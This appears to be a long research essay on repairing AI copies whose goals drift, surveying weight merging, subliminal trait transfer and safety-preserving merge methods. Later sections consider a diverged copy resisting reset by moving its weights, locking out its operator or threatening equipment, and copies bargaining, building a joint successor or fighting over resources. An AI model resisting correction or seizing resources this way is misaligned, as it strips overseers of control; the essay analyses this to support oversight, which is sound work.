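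In Hu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, every merged model scored between 57.8 and 59.3 for safety, below both the earlier version (60.3) and the assistant (82.8). This doesn't quite support their claim that no merged model was less safe than the earlier version. The shortfall is small and could be noise, but it shows that a merged model's score doesn't have to fall between those of its two parents.

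In these models the later version was the safer one, so moving back did harm. When a copy has drifted, its checkpoint should have the better goals, so moving back might help. Because the losses are uneven, a small step back could remove most of the unwanted change and keep most of the new skill, but it could just as easily remove the skill first. An operator can't predict from these results which will happen, so it would have to test each mixture for goals as well as ability.

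### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal it may say "cat" much more often than before.

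The explanation that Cloud and colleagues offered relies on a common origin. A simplified version shows why it matters for copies. Let Δ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and suppose the two are close. Let J be the table of how much each of the student's outputs on the training text would change if each weight changed slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

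step = η JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product of the step with Δ:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the teacher's outputs on that text differ from the student's, the student moves at least slightly towards the teacher's weights, which also contain its other traits. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the original argument also assumes a single step from shared starting weights, whereas real training takes many steps.

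This could help or harm copies, depending on which one is the teacher. Training a diverged copy on almost any text from a tested checkpoint might help restore traits that nobody knows how to describe or test for. But a diverged copy's changed goal might also spread to healthy copies trained on its reports or code, even if that material looks harmless. An operator that trains its copies on one another's work, as many would want to do, might spread a bad trait without noticing.

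The strength of the effect depends greatly on how closely the two models are related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models on number sequences. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did.

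| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that teacher and student must share their starting weights. These results show that transfer is possible without shared starting weights but usually much weaker. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Copies of one system are in the top row until their weights change, so they are unusually easy both to repair this way and to contaminate.

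Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model, but that model has only 160 million weights and had not been trained as an assistant. It is therefore uncertain how much the effect would matter when an operator retrains all the weights of a large assistant.

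The student's context also made a large difference. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation). With an adapter of one size, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about its favourite animal when given the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Similarly, a trait that an operator restored under one set of instructions might not appear when the copy worked under another, and a harmful trait could stay hidden for the same reason.

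Traits can also pass through on-policy distillation, the method that Thinking Machines used. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text and trained them on the probabilities of a teacher that favoured a particular animal. They removed texts that mentioned the animal, but the students still came to favour it. In this setting, transfer was not consistently stronger when teacher and student came from the same model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the animal's name. When the researchers left out animal names in one version of the method, transfer fell sharply, though it did not disappear when teacher and student came from the same model.

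A checkpoint used to repair a copy may pass on its own faults as well as its good behaviour. An attempt to restore one preference could also alter similar ones that the operator didn't intend to change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits similar to the teacher's often become more likely in the student too.

Filtering the training data gives limited protection, and removing every mention of a trait isn't enough. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers largely destroyed the signal, which suggests that copies could rewrite one another's work before learning from it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred, students from the Pythia model family still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from another family,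 OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%.

A bad trait might also persist if each generation of copies learned from the last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through chains of models and found that a trait that reached the first student weakened only slowly after that. An operator could limit how much material the copies exchange, but this might not help much. In the on-policy tests by Tang and colleagues, reusing a few hundred texts produced about 90% as much transfer as using 20,000 different ones.

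## Merging the weights of diverged copies

A reset discards what a copy has learned, and distillation needs a teacher with the right goals. Merging, which combines the weights of several copies into one model, seems to avoid both problems. An operator could take ten copies that had spent a year on different work, combine their weights, and load the result into all ten, so that their weights were identical again. Developers already merge specialised models to pool their skills without further training. There is far less research on how merging affects a model's values.

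### Why copies can be averaged at all

Averaging two neural networks weight by weight usually produces nonsense if the networks have separate origins. For example, suppose one network's first neuron responds to dates and its second to names, while another network has them the other way round. In the averaged network, both neurons respond half to dates and half to names, so it can no longer tell dates from names.

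The neurons in a layer of just ten can be arranged in about 3.6 million equivalent ways, so separate training runs are unlikely to end up with the same arrangement. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes methods that match the neurons of two networks before averaging their weights. Even after matching, the spread of the merged network's activations may be different from the original networks', which needs a further correction.

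Copies from one checkpoint can skip these steps, because fine-tuning usually leaves each neuron in its original role. Song and Zheng consider the shared starting point the most important factor in successful merging. They explain it in terms of loss, a measure of a model's errors on some set of data. If loss is the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible set of weights, fine-tuned copies usually stay in the same valley, and a straight line between them crosses no high ridge. For two copies with weights W₁ and W₂, the extra loss from averaging has a limit:

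loss of the average − average of the losses ≤ (L / 8) × ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

Here L is an upper bound on how sharply the landscape can curve. If the copies move twice as far apart, the limit in the guarantee becomes four times as large, so the guarantee weakens the longer they learn separately. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to measure the loss. Two copies can be in the same valley for solving mathematics problems but in different valleys for loyalty to a client.

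Models with a common origin can still merge badly. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tested all 2,415 pairs of 70 image classifiers that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning settings. In a substantial fraction of pairs, merging reduced accuracy both on images like those in training and on less familiar ones. Merging improved accuracy on both kinds of images only in pairs whose weights had changed in similar directions during fine-tuning, and only in some of those.

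### Averaging and adding

The simplest merge of *n* copies is the average of their weights:

W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with weight differences. If W₀ is the checkpoint and τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀ is the weight difference of copy *i*, the merged weights are

W = W₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1 this adds every copy's whole change to the checkpoint. With λ = 1/n it gives the same result as averaging.

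Suppose that ten copies have each learned a different skill, and that the tenth has also acquired an unwanted goal. Averaging their weights keeps only a tenth of the unwanted change, but also only a tenth of each useful one. Adding the changes together keeps all of them in full. Any λ in between keeps the same fraction of the unwanted change as of the useful ones, so no single λ can remove the unwanted change and preserve the rest.

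Averaging works better when the copies have learned the same thing, because it preserves the changes they share. If all ten copies studied the same new regulations and their weights changed in the same way, the average keeps that change in full, while cutting a drift found in only one copy to a tenth of its size. But averaging also preserves shared faults. If six of the ten copies had drifted in the same way, the average would keep 60% of that drift.

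### Why a tenth of the change may not have a tenth of the effect

These fractions describe weights, and behaviour can change by a very different amount. A model that takes its highest-scoring action can switch abruptly from one action to another. Suppose the original model scores an honest report 2 points above a flattering one, and the drift has raised the flattering report's score by 30 points. Even if scores change in proportion to weights, a tenth of the drift adds 3 points, so the merged model still flatters. If the drift had added only 10 points, a tenth of it would add 1, and the merged model would be honest.

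Scores don't reliably change in proportion to weights either. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) tested whether the effect of a merge can be predicted by calculating how the outputs respond to a tiny step away from the pretrained checkpoint, then scaling up the result. In three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the predicted change in outputs was almost at right angles to the real one, so the prediction was nearly useless. Predictions calculated from the model receiving the merge were much better, although a complete merge needed a second calculation partway along. In pilot tests on language models, predictions from the checkpoint were weaker but still had some value.

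Small changes to the weights can also have large effects. When Hu and colleagues moved Gemma's weights a tenth of the way back toward their earlier values, the model lost most of its added safety.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) analyses how far a merge moves the weights from where copy *k* would want them:

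dₖ = (sum of λτⱼ over the other copies) + (λ − 1)τₖ

The first part is what the other copies bring in, and the second is what copy *k* loses of its own change. Averaging ten copies removes 90% of each copy's own change. Adding the differences removes none of it, but brings in the full changes from the other nine. The analysis then weights the square of dₖ by how steeply copy *k*'s loss curves in each direction. With a curvature of 100, a move of 0.1 counts as 100 × 0.1² = 1, while with a curvature of 0.01, a move of 5 counts as only 0.25. A short move by a drifted copy could therefore have a larger effect than a long one.

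### Signs, importance and distance

Several methods try to resolve conflicts between copies before combining them. TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, first discards the smallest changes in each copy. Then, for each weight, it totals the increases and the decreases across the copies and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total.

The vote adds up the sizes of the changes in each direction, so one copy can outvote nine. Suppose nine copies lower a weight by 0.01 each and a drifted copy raises it by 0.2. The increase wins, 0.2 to 0.09, and the merged change is +0.2, whereas plain averaging would give +0.011. If only the drifted copy had changed the weight, TIES would again keep its whole change instead of a tenth. This is a sensible way to preserve a specialist's skill, but it would also preserve its drift. Giving each copy one equal vote would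 fix the case where nine copies disagree with the drifted one, but not the case where only the drifted copy changed the weight, because the other copies would have no change to vote with.

Another approach gives more say to the copy for which a weight is more important. Fisher-weighted averaging estimates how strongly each copy's outputs depend on each weight, then calculates

W = (F₁W₁ + F₂W₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

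where F₁ and F₂ are the two estimates of importance. If a weight is 2.0 in a copy where its importance is 9, and 3.0 in a copy where its importance is 1, the merged value is 2.1. But a weight can be important because a skill depends on it or because a new goal does, and the formula treats the two alike.

The distance a copy has moved offers a third guide. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, developed a system that learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. It leaves the model's weights alone and trains small edits to its activations, with similar tasks sharing an edit. After training on a new task, it updates the shared edit:

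new edit = w × trained edit + (1 − w) × old edit, where w = h / (h + k)

Here *k* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after training, measured on the new task. The constant *h* is the divergence at which the trained edit gets half the weight.

| Divergence from the old edit (k) | Weight of the trained edit (w) |
|---|---|
| h/9 | 0.9 |
| h | 0.5 |
| 3h | 0.25 |
| 9h | 0.1 |

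For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so a change with a divergence of 9h moves about three times as far as one with a divergence of h. After weighting, the larger change contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 units and the smaller one contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so past a certain point, moving further reduces a change's total influence.

Under this approximation, Hossen and colleagues prove that one update can change an older task's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most √(*ch*/8). The factor *c*, which nobody knows in advance, measures how much more sensitive the older task is to the update than the new task is. With *h* = 0.08 and *c* = 1, the limit is 0.1. If *c* is 100, the limit is 1, which gives no protection because it covers the whole scale.

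So the rule helps only if harm increases with distance. There is some evidence of this for forgetting. Earlier research found that when training changes all of a model's weights, divergence on a new task predicts how much the model forgets. Hossen and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this holds for their edits.

The case is much weaker for goals. A copy that has learned a lot of law may have diverged widely without changing its aims. Another copy that would betray its client only in a rare crisis may give almost the same outputs as before on ordinary work. CRAFT's rule, if applied to copies, could give a weight of 0.5 to the honest copy with a divergence of h, and 0.9 to the disloyal copy with a divergence of h/9.

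### Interference as copies are combined

When an operator merges copies, one copy's changes can also damage another's skills. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to measure this interference before merging. For each weight, the method calculates the variance of the changes across the models.

| Changes that two copies make to a weight | Average change | Interference |
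|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | +2 | 0 |
| +2 and −2 | 0 | 4 |
| +2 and 0 | +1 | 1 |

Two copies that drift in exactly the same way have no interference, however harmful the drift is. In the last row, only one copy has changed the weight, and that change could represent a useful skill or a new goal.

Lee and colleagues calculated a risk score from interference, the number of models and the strength of the merge, and tested it on 22 merges of two to eight models. Fifteen of the merged models averaged no more than a point below the base model across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the other seven collapsed. The score flagged five of the seven that collapsed and none of the other fifteen. Merges with more disagreement between signs, which TIES tries to resolve, were less likely to collapse.

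| Models merged, all from Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | Plain merge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Mathematics, coding and a general assistant | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Six publicly released models | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Eight models that the researchers fine-tuned | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Mathematics and finance | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Coding and its assistant version | 68.1 | 39.3 |

The way Lee and colleagues merged the models explains much of why merging more of them looks safer in these results. They scaled every model's change down to the size of the smallest, which is probably why the failed merge of mathematics and coding worked once an assistant was added. After averaging the scaled changes, they divided by the number of models again, so in a merge of eight, each model contributed only 1/64 of its scaled change. A merge that adds so little will usually stay close to the base model,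 but it may not keep much of what the models learned.

The risk score missed the last two merges in the table. In both, only a few per cent of the interference came from opposing changes, so most of it came from weights that one model had changed much more than the other. One drifted copy among nine stable ones could produce the same pattern, so this gap in the score is worrying for an operator. But the pattern alone doesn't mean a merge will fail. A merge of two versions of Llama had even less opposition and scored 64.5, above the base model's 59.3.

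Fisher-weighted averaging, which resolves conflicts by importance, did not improve the merge of mathematics and coding. It scored 47.5, slightly below the plain merge. PRISM, the method Lee and colleagues developed, scored 67.8. It averages the changes, removes those that are small compared with the interference, and shrinks the rest. It kept changes to 0.1% of the weights, and their total size was 2.2% of the plain average's.

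Shrinking the whole average to 2.2% of its size gave a score of 68.1, so most of the recovery came from moving back towards the base model. PRISM kept more coding skill than simple shrinking did, but it solved 30.2% of a set of harder mathematics problems, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist. Merging diverged copies this way would be close to resetting them, removing most of their drift and much of their learning.

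In *Towards Continual Learning* (October 2026), Chavan, Sareen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one Qwen3 model separately on science, medicine and finance. They added the weight differences to the original model without scaling them down, then compared the merged model with each specialist in that specialist's field. With ordinary fine-tuning, the specialists' changes interfered strongly with each other, and merging three specialists did more damage than merging two.

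The interference was much smaller when the researchers restricted the original fine-tuning. In each weight matrix, they protected the strongest 99% of the singular directions, which carry most of its effect, and let training change only the rest. Merged pairs then stayed close to their specialists' accuracy, and a merge of three lost accuracy much more slowly. Operators who plan to merge copies later could train them this way from the start. But a changed goal learned within the permitted directions would presumably also survive the merge better, since reducing interference helps to preserve whatever the copies have learned.

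### How long copies can stay apart

Lee and colleagues also tested a situation that resembles copies given different jobs, training one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. The risk score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. After a billion tokens each, the two copies still merged harmlessly.

The researchers then trained both copies for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. Each copy got better at predicting text in its own field, but their plain merge scored 35.8, against the base model's 56.1. The risk score had predicted this collapse. By extrapolation, the pair would have needed about 7.5 billion tokens each to reach the danger threshold at the lower learning rate.

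Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, fine-tuned thousands of image classifiers on 20 tasks and found a similar pattern, in which longer training first improved the merged model and then made it worse. Their theory also predicts that the risk rises with the square of the learning rate.

An operator that relies on merging would therefore have to merge its copies often. It could track the risk score as the copies learned and merge them before the score passed the threshold. The score takes only minutes to compute on an ordinary processor, but it predicts loss of ability from merging, and a copy's goals could change long before its skills stopped combining well with those of other copies.

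### What merging does to safety

Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that one misaligned model could dominate the safety behaviour of a merged model, according to *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The merged model gave more toxic answers, and attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded more often. Its scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so an operator who tested only those tasks would have missed the problem.

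Roy and colleagues responded with AlignMerge, which starts from an assistant that the operator already considers aligned. It chooses how to change this assistant's weights by minimising the sum of three penalties. The first increases with the merged model's distance from the specialists, to preserve their skills. The second increases with movement in directions to which the model's alignment is sensitive. The third applies only if an overall alignment score falls below a chosen minimum.

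A one-weight example shows how the first two work together. Suppose a specialist has changed a weight by 1, and the penalty for moving in that direction is 9 times the square of the movement. AlignMerge would choose the change δ that minimises

(δ − 1)² + 9δ²

Here δ = 0.1, so the merge keeps a tenth of the specialist's change. If alignment didn't depend on that weight, the second term would be zero and the merge would keep the whole change. Plain averaging would keep the same fraction in both cases.

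Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. They merged safety-trained models with specialists, then scored the merged models on toxicity, another model's judgement of their answers, and the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how clearly a model's activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. They report that AlignMerge did consistently better on all three than TIES, Fisher-weighted averaging and two other methods designed for safety. It also matched or beat the best specialist at reasoning and following instructions.

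The improvement in AQI is weaker evidence than the others, because AlignMerge optimises AQI directly as the alignment score in its third penalty. The drop in toxicity is stronger evidence, but it still depends on having a trustworthy anchor and knowing which directions affect alignment.

Two other methods for safer merging need similar knowledge, because someone must first decide which model is safe. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combine a specialist's weight difference with one from alignment training. They found that this made specialists safer while preserving their usefulness. *SafeMERGE* goes layer by layer, merging in weights from a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned model has departed from safe behaviour.

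Merging can also cause problems when each model was trained for a good purpose. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) merged models trained separately to be helpful, honest or harmless. Noise from the models' preference training accumulated as the number of models rose from 3 to 12. Their method for reducing this noise scored 1% to 3% higher than other merging methods. In each layer, it gives more weight to models with a greater number of unusually large changes, whereas CRAFT gives less weight to larger changes. Each rule may suit the problem it was designed for, but neither distinguishes large changes that reflect valuable lessons from those that reflect new goals.

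Merging can also favour one copy's values over the other's. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to recognise harmful requests and the other to refuse them. The tendency to refuse overwrote the ability to recognise harm, even though the two weight changes were nearly at right angles, which might suggest that they wouldn't interfere with each other.

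All of these safety results concern refusals, toxic text or judgements about whether a prompt is harmful. None of them would show that a copy had come to care more about winning than about its client. The capability studies are even less relevant to whether a copy's goals have changed, and Lee and colleagues caution that their merged models need separate safety tests.

Misalignment that spreads from narrow training, as in the bad-advice models, may be more like a changed goal, which would also affect many kinds of work. But *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied how to steer this misalignment through activations, and much less often whether it survives merging.

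### Merging without knowing which copy is wrong

Merging can make copies agree, since loading the merged weights into all of them removes every difference between their weights. Like restoring the weights from a checkpoint, it leaves their contexts unchanged. The merged model may have a goal that none of the copies had, or the goal of whichever copy influenced it most.

If many copies had learned much the same things and only one had drifted slightly, averaging their weights could plausibly correct the drift without anyone identifying the drifted copy. The average would keep most of the learning and might weaken the drift enough to stop it affecting decisions. To be sure of this, an operator would need to test the merged model's goals with the same behavioural tests that might have exposed the drifted copy.

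Diluted drift can also accumulate over repeated merges. Suppose that in each round, ten copies start from a shared checkpoint, one drifts by the same amount in the same direction, and the operator averages all ten to make the next checkpoint. Each round adds a tenth of that drift to the checkpoint. After ten rounds, the checkpoint contains as much drift as the one diverged copy did in the first round, and all ten copies have it. Comparing the copies with one another would not reveal this shared drift.

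AlignMerge comes closer to a general repair, because the operator can use it without knowing which copy is at fault. The operator does need a copy or checkpoint whose values they trust, and a way to identify the directions that affect those values. For refusals, researchers can find such directions from examples of safe and unsafe requests. Nobody has shown how to find them for a long-term goal, especially when the operator doesn't yet know the goal has changed.

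An operator who keeps the checkpoint and every copy's weight difference can reverse a mistaken merge. If a copy turns out to have diverged, the operator can recalculate the merge without it, which gives exactly the weights that the other copies would have produced. But anything the merged model has learned since the original merge would have to be learned again or carried over, and the diverged copy may have influenced that learning.

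## Whether a diverged copy would accept repair

Resetting, retraining and merging all change a copy's goals, and a copy may have the means to prevent that. A copy that runs a data centre could move its weights to another machine, lock the operator out or threaten to damage equipment. Whether it would do so depends on how it judges the repair, and a diverged copy will judge by its new goals instead of the original ones.

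Suppose a copy that negotiates for a client has come to care only about winning. After a reset, it would sometimes concede when that served the client, so the reset would make things worse as judged by its current goal. Hao and Ho found that models trained to identify with their weights, goals or preferences more often rejected replacing that attribute in hypothetical scenarios.

A diverged copy won't always refuse repair. If it doesn't know that its goals have changed, it will expect the verifier to find nothing wrong. If its goals have changed only slightly, they may still include accepting correction. A loyal copy might object to a reset because the reset would erase knowledge that serves the original goals. So neither refusal nor consent proves whether a copy has diverged.

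### Agreeing before the copies separate

Consent to repair is easiest to get before any copying, when there is one system with one goal. The system can't tell which of its future copies will drift, but a rule that every diverged copy must be reset serves its goal whichever one does. Once a copy has diverged, it has a reason to want the rule abolished.

As Shulman pointed out, an original that cares equally about its future copies has a reason to make them care equally about one another. Suppose one copy can gain 10 hours of computing time through an action that makes the other lose 20. A copy that cares only about itself would take the action. The original would count it as a net loss of 10 hours, so before copying itself, it would want to make both copies unwilling to take such actions. It would also want them to accept repair if a diverged copy would harm the others more than it benefited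 itself.

A copy whose goals have changed may no longer care about the original's reasons for accepting repair. Concern for the other copies is a value that can drift, and a copy will keep a promise only while it cares about keeping it or fears the consequences of breaking it. Shulman's short-lived copies would consent to deletion in advance, but if a copy's values change sooner than expected, that consent helps only if something other than the copy carries out the deletion.

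An operator could keep the weights on machines that the copies don't control and give each copy permissions that expire. A copy that refused a reset would still lose its access. The operator could also require fresh copies of the tested checkpoint to approve any change to the reset rule, because drifted copies might try to weaken it.

A misaligned AI with no outside operator would have to put some of its own copies in charge of these reset controls, and those copies could drift too. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams for rival countries, in which every member would have its own way to alert the outside world. The messages would be public and too short to contain hidden codes. Copies could guard their controls in a similar way, although a fault they all shared could still affect the whole team.

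### Building a successor together

If no earlier agreement binds the copies, they may have to bargain. On SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Wei Dai and Tim Freeman discussed one way to do this. Two AI systems with different goals would build a new system together and transfer their resources to it.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the choice between trading and merging to the one that companies face. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each lacks information that the other has. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has more trouble getting its staff to serve its interests. Dai thought AI systems could avoid that trouble by creating a successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that the system prefers.

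For two copies, A and B, the procedure would be:

1. They exchange proposals until they agree on how the successor will make decisions.
2. They build it together, and each monitors the construction.
3. Each checks that the successor will follow the agreement.
4. Each transfers its computers, money, passwords and information.
5. Both original copies shut down.

The fourth step is dangerous for whichever copy transfers its resources first, because the other could keep its own and attack. As a safeguard, forum contributors suggested that A and B program the successor to pursue the compromise only if both complete their transfers. If one fails to transfer, the successor would act exactly as the other would.

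One contributor described a simple version for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players submit the same program to a trusted service, which builds one machine to run it. Each player can then let the machine move on that player's behalf. The program cooperates if both players do this and defects otherwise, so neither gains by choosing its own move, just as neither gained by departing from Tennenholtz's matching programs.

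Outside such a game, each copy would have several things to verify:

| What a copy must check | When | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The successor will pursue the agreed goal | Before transferring anything | It has a hidden behaviour that favours the other copy |
| The shared machine is running that successor | During construction and at the transfer | The other copy has altered the machine or the program |
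| The other copy has transferred everything | During the transfer | It has kept money, passwords or a backup |
| The other copy has shut down | After the transfer | Another instance is still running elsewhere |

Dai expected it to be much easier to verify a new AI while building it than to prove what code an existing one is running. That is plausible for a program whose goal appears in readable code, but less so for a neural network, because even a complete training record doesn't show what goal the network has learned.

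Dai also considered systems that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they did. Copies could try this through fine-tuning. But as groups of such systems combined, there might eventually be only two left, with no third party to check them.

### What each copy could gain

Suppose that A still has the original goal, B has diverged, and between them they control all the available resources. A fight would destroy 30% of the resources and leave the winner with the other 70%. A would win with probability 60%. Their expected shares from fighting are

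A: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

B: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

Suppose also that their values are linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to them. A then values a certain share of 0.42 as highly as the fight. If a peaceful deal gives A a share *x* and B the rest, both copies do at least as well as by fighting when

x ≥ 0.42 and 1 − x ≥ 0.28

Any *x* between 0.42 and 0.72 meets both conditions. The range is 0.30 wide because the copies are dividing the 30% that a fight would have destroyed.

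The copies still have to choose a point in that range. *values handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes superintelligent systems merging in proportion to their strength or their chance of winning a war. That would give A 0.60 and B 0.40. Splitting the savings equally would give A 0.57 and B 0.43. Both copies would do better under either deal than by fighting, but A prefers the first and B the second.

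A copy can have bargaining power even with a small chance of winning a fight. If B had a 1% chance of winning but could destroy 30% of the resources, A would expect to end up with 69.3% of them after a fight. A would therefore do better to give B any share below 30.7%. But giving B a share would encourage other copies to make similar threats. An operator would do better to reset copies early and limit how much damage any one of them can do.

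### Why the copies might fight anyway

The example assumes that both copies know the odds. If A believes it will win with probability *a*, and B believes it will win with probability *b*, a split acceptable to both exists only if

0.7 × (a + b) ≤ 1

Suppose a fight would destroy 30% of the resources, and A estimates its chance of winning at 80% while B estimates its own at 70%. A will want at least 56% of the resources and B at least 49%. That adds up to 105%, so no deal is possible. If a fight would destroy only 5% of the resources, much less overconfidence would prevent a deal.

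Sharing information could bring their estimates closer together, but each copy has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A copy may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, if B's advantage is a security flaw it has found in A's computers, showing A the flaw would let A fix it. It should help that copies know a lot about each other's original abilities, so their estimates are more likely to differ over what each has learned or acquired since they separated.

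Doubts about compliance can also prevent a deal. Suppose the agreement gives A 0.60 if B complies, but A will end up with only 0.10 if it transfers its resources and B then cheats. If *q* is the probability that B complies, A should accept only if

0.60q + 0.10(1 − q) ≥ 0.42

This requires *q* to be at least 0.64. With a working safeguard, A would be about where it started if B failed to transfer, with an expected share of 0.42 from a fight, so A could accept no matter how little it trusted B. But the safeguard works only if the successor can tell when B has not transferred everything. If B hands over most of its computers but hides a backup, the successor may begin to carry out the compromise while B prepares an attack.

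### Why a weighted sum may need a lottery

Even if both copies comply, maximising a weighted sum of their utilities may not produce the split they agreed on. With linear values, A's utility is its share *x* and B's is 1 − x. If the successor gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, it maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

The total is highest when *x* is 1, so A gets everything and B gets nothing, although B could have expected 0.28 from a fight. With equal weights the total is always 0.5, so the successor has no reason to prefer one split to another.

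A lottery solves this. The successor could adopt A's goal alone with probability 0.57 and B's goal alone with probability 0.43. Those would also be their expected shares, and both are better than fighting. For resources that the copies can divide, they could instead use equal weights and tell the successor to break ties in favour of the agreed split. A lottery is more useful when the disputed thing can't be divided, such as which of two incompatible designs to build. It should take place only after both transfers, because otherwise the loser could still fight.

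A weighted sum works better if each additional unit of resources matters less than the one before. For example, if each copy's utility is the square root of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A about 69% of the resources and B about 31%. The copies would also have to agree on a common scale for their utilities, because multiplying all of A's utilities by ten would leave A's preferences unchanged but greatly increase A's influence on the sum.

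After a year of different work, the copies may also have different beliefs about the world. Dai's successor would average their initial beliefs as well as their utility functions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers a machine built jointly by two players, where no other policy could make one player better off without making the other worse off, each by its own beliefs. The machine must judge how well an action serves each player's goal by that player's own beliefs, and over time it must give more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

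Suppose the two goals start with equal priority, and the successor then observes something that A's beliefs gave an 80% probability and B's gave 40%. A's goal then has twice the priority of B's. After ten such observations in a row, the ratio is 1,024 to 1.

Both copies might accept this in advance because each expects its own beliefs to predict better. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares it to a contract that settles bets between the parties, which they must remain willing to uphold afterwards. The loser can no longer withdraw if both copies have transferred everything and shut down, but it may still have enough resources to break the agreement if they have only modified themselves to share a goal.

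### Copies with no utility function to combine

Today's language models have no known component that works as a utility function, so it is unclear what two copies would average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 forum discussion, opens with this objection, arguing that if AI systems have no explicit utility functions, saying they could merge utility functions is not much better than saying humans could. The discussion also expresses doubt that AIs could understand each other's code, or build secure test environments any more easily than humans can.

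One participant asked what would happen if billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann worked for people around the world and decided they should be in charge. The objector doubted they would decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself isn't trivial, and thought most would probably end up working for the people who had created them or worked most closely with them.

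One reply was that AI systems that improve themselves may eventually develop an explicit statement of their values, which would protect them against drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. Another was that systems without utility functions could still negotiate a compromise and jointly build a successor with the agreed values. The second reply fits language models better, since they can already discuss how a successor should behave in particular cases. They could turn the agreed answers into training data, but each copy would still need to know whether the successor would follow the agreement in cases the data didn't cover.

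Copies could also coordinate by serving the same person. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai pointed out that AI workers who all try to do what their chief executive wants can coordinate without explicit utility functions. But a copy that no longer cares what the chief executive wants would have no reason to cooperate with the others.

### Compromise is different from repair

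A joint successor might end the conflict between two copies, but it wouldn't restore the original goal. In the example, B's new goal would receive between 28% and 58% of the resources, or an equivalent chance of controlling all of them. An operator who wanted the original goal back would count this as a loss, though perhaps a smaller one than a fight would cause.

Repeated compromises could leave few resources for the original goal. Suppose a new copy diverges in a different way each year, and each settlement devotes 60% of the resources to the goals from before that year's divergence. After five settlements, the original goal would get 0.6⁵ of the resources, or about 8%.

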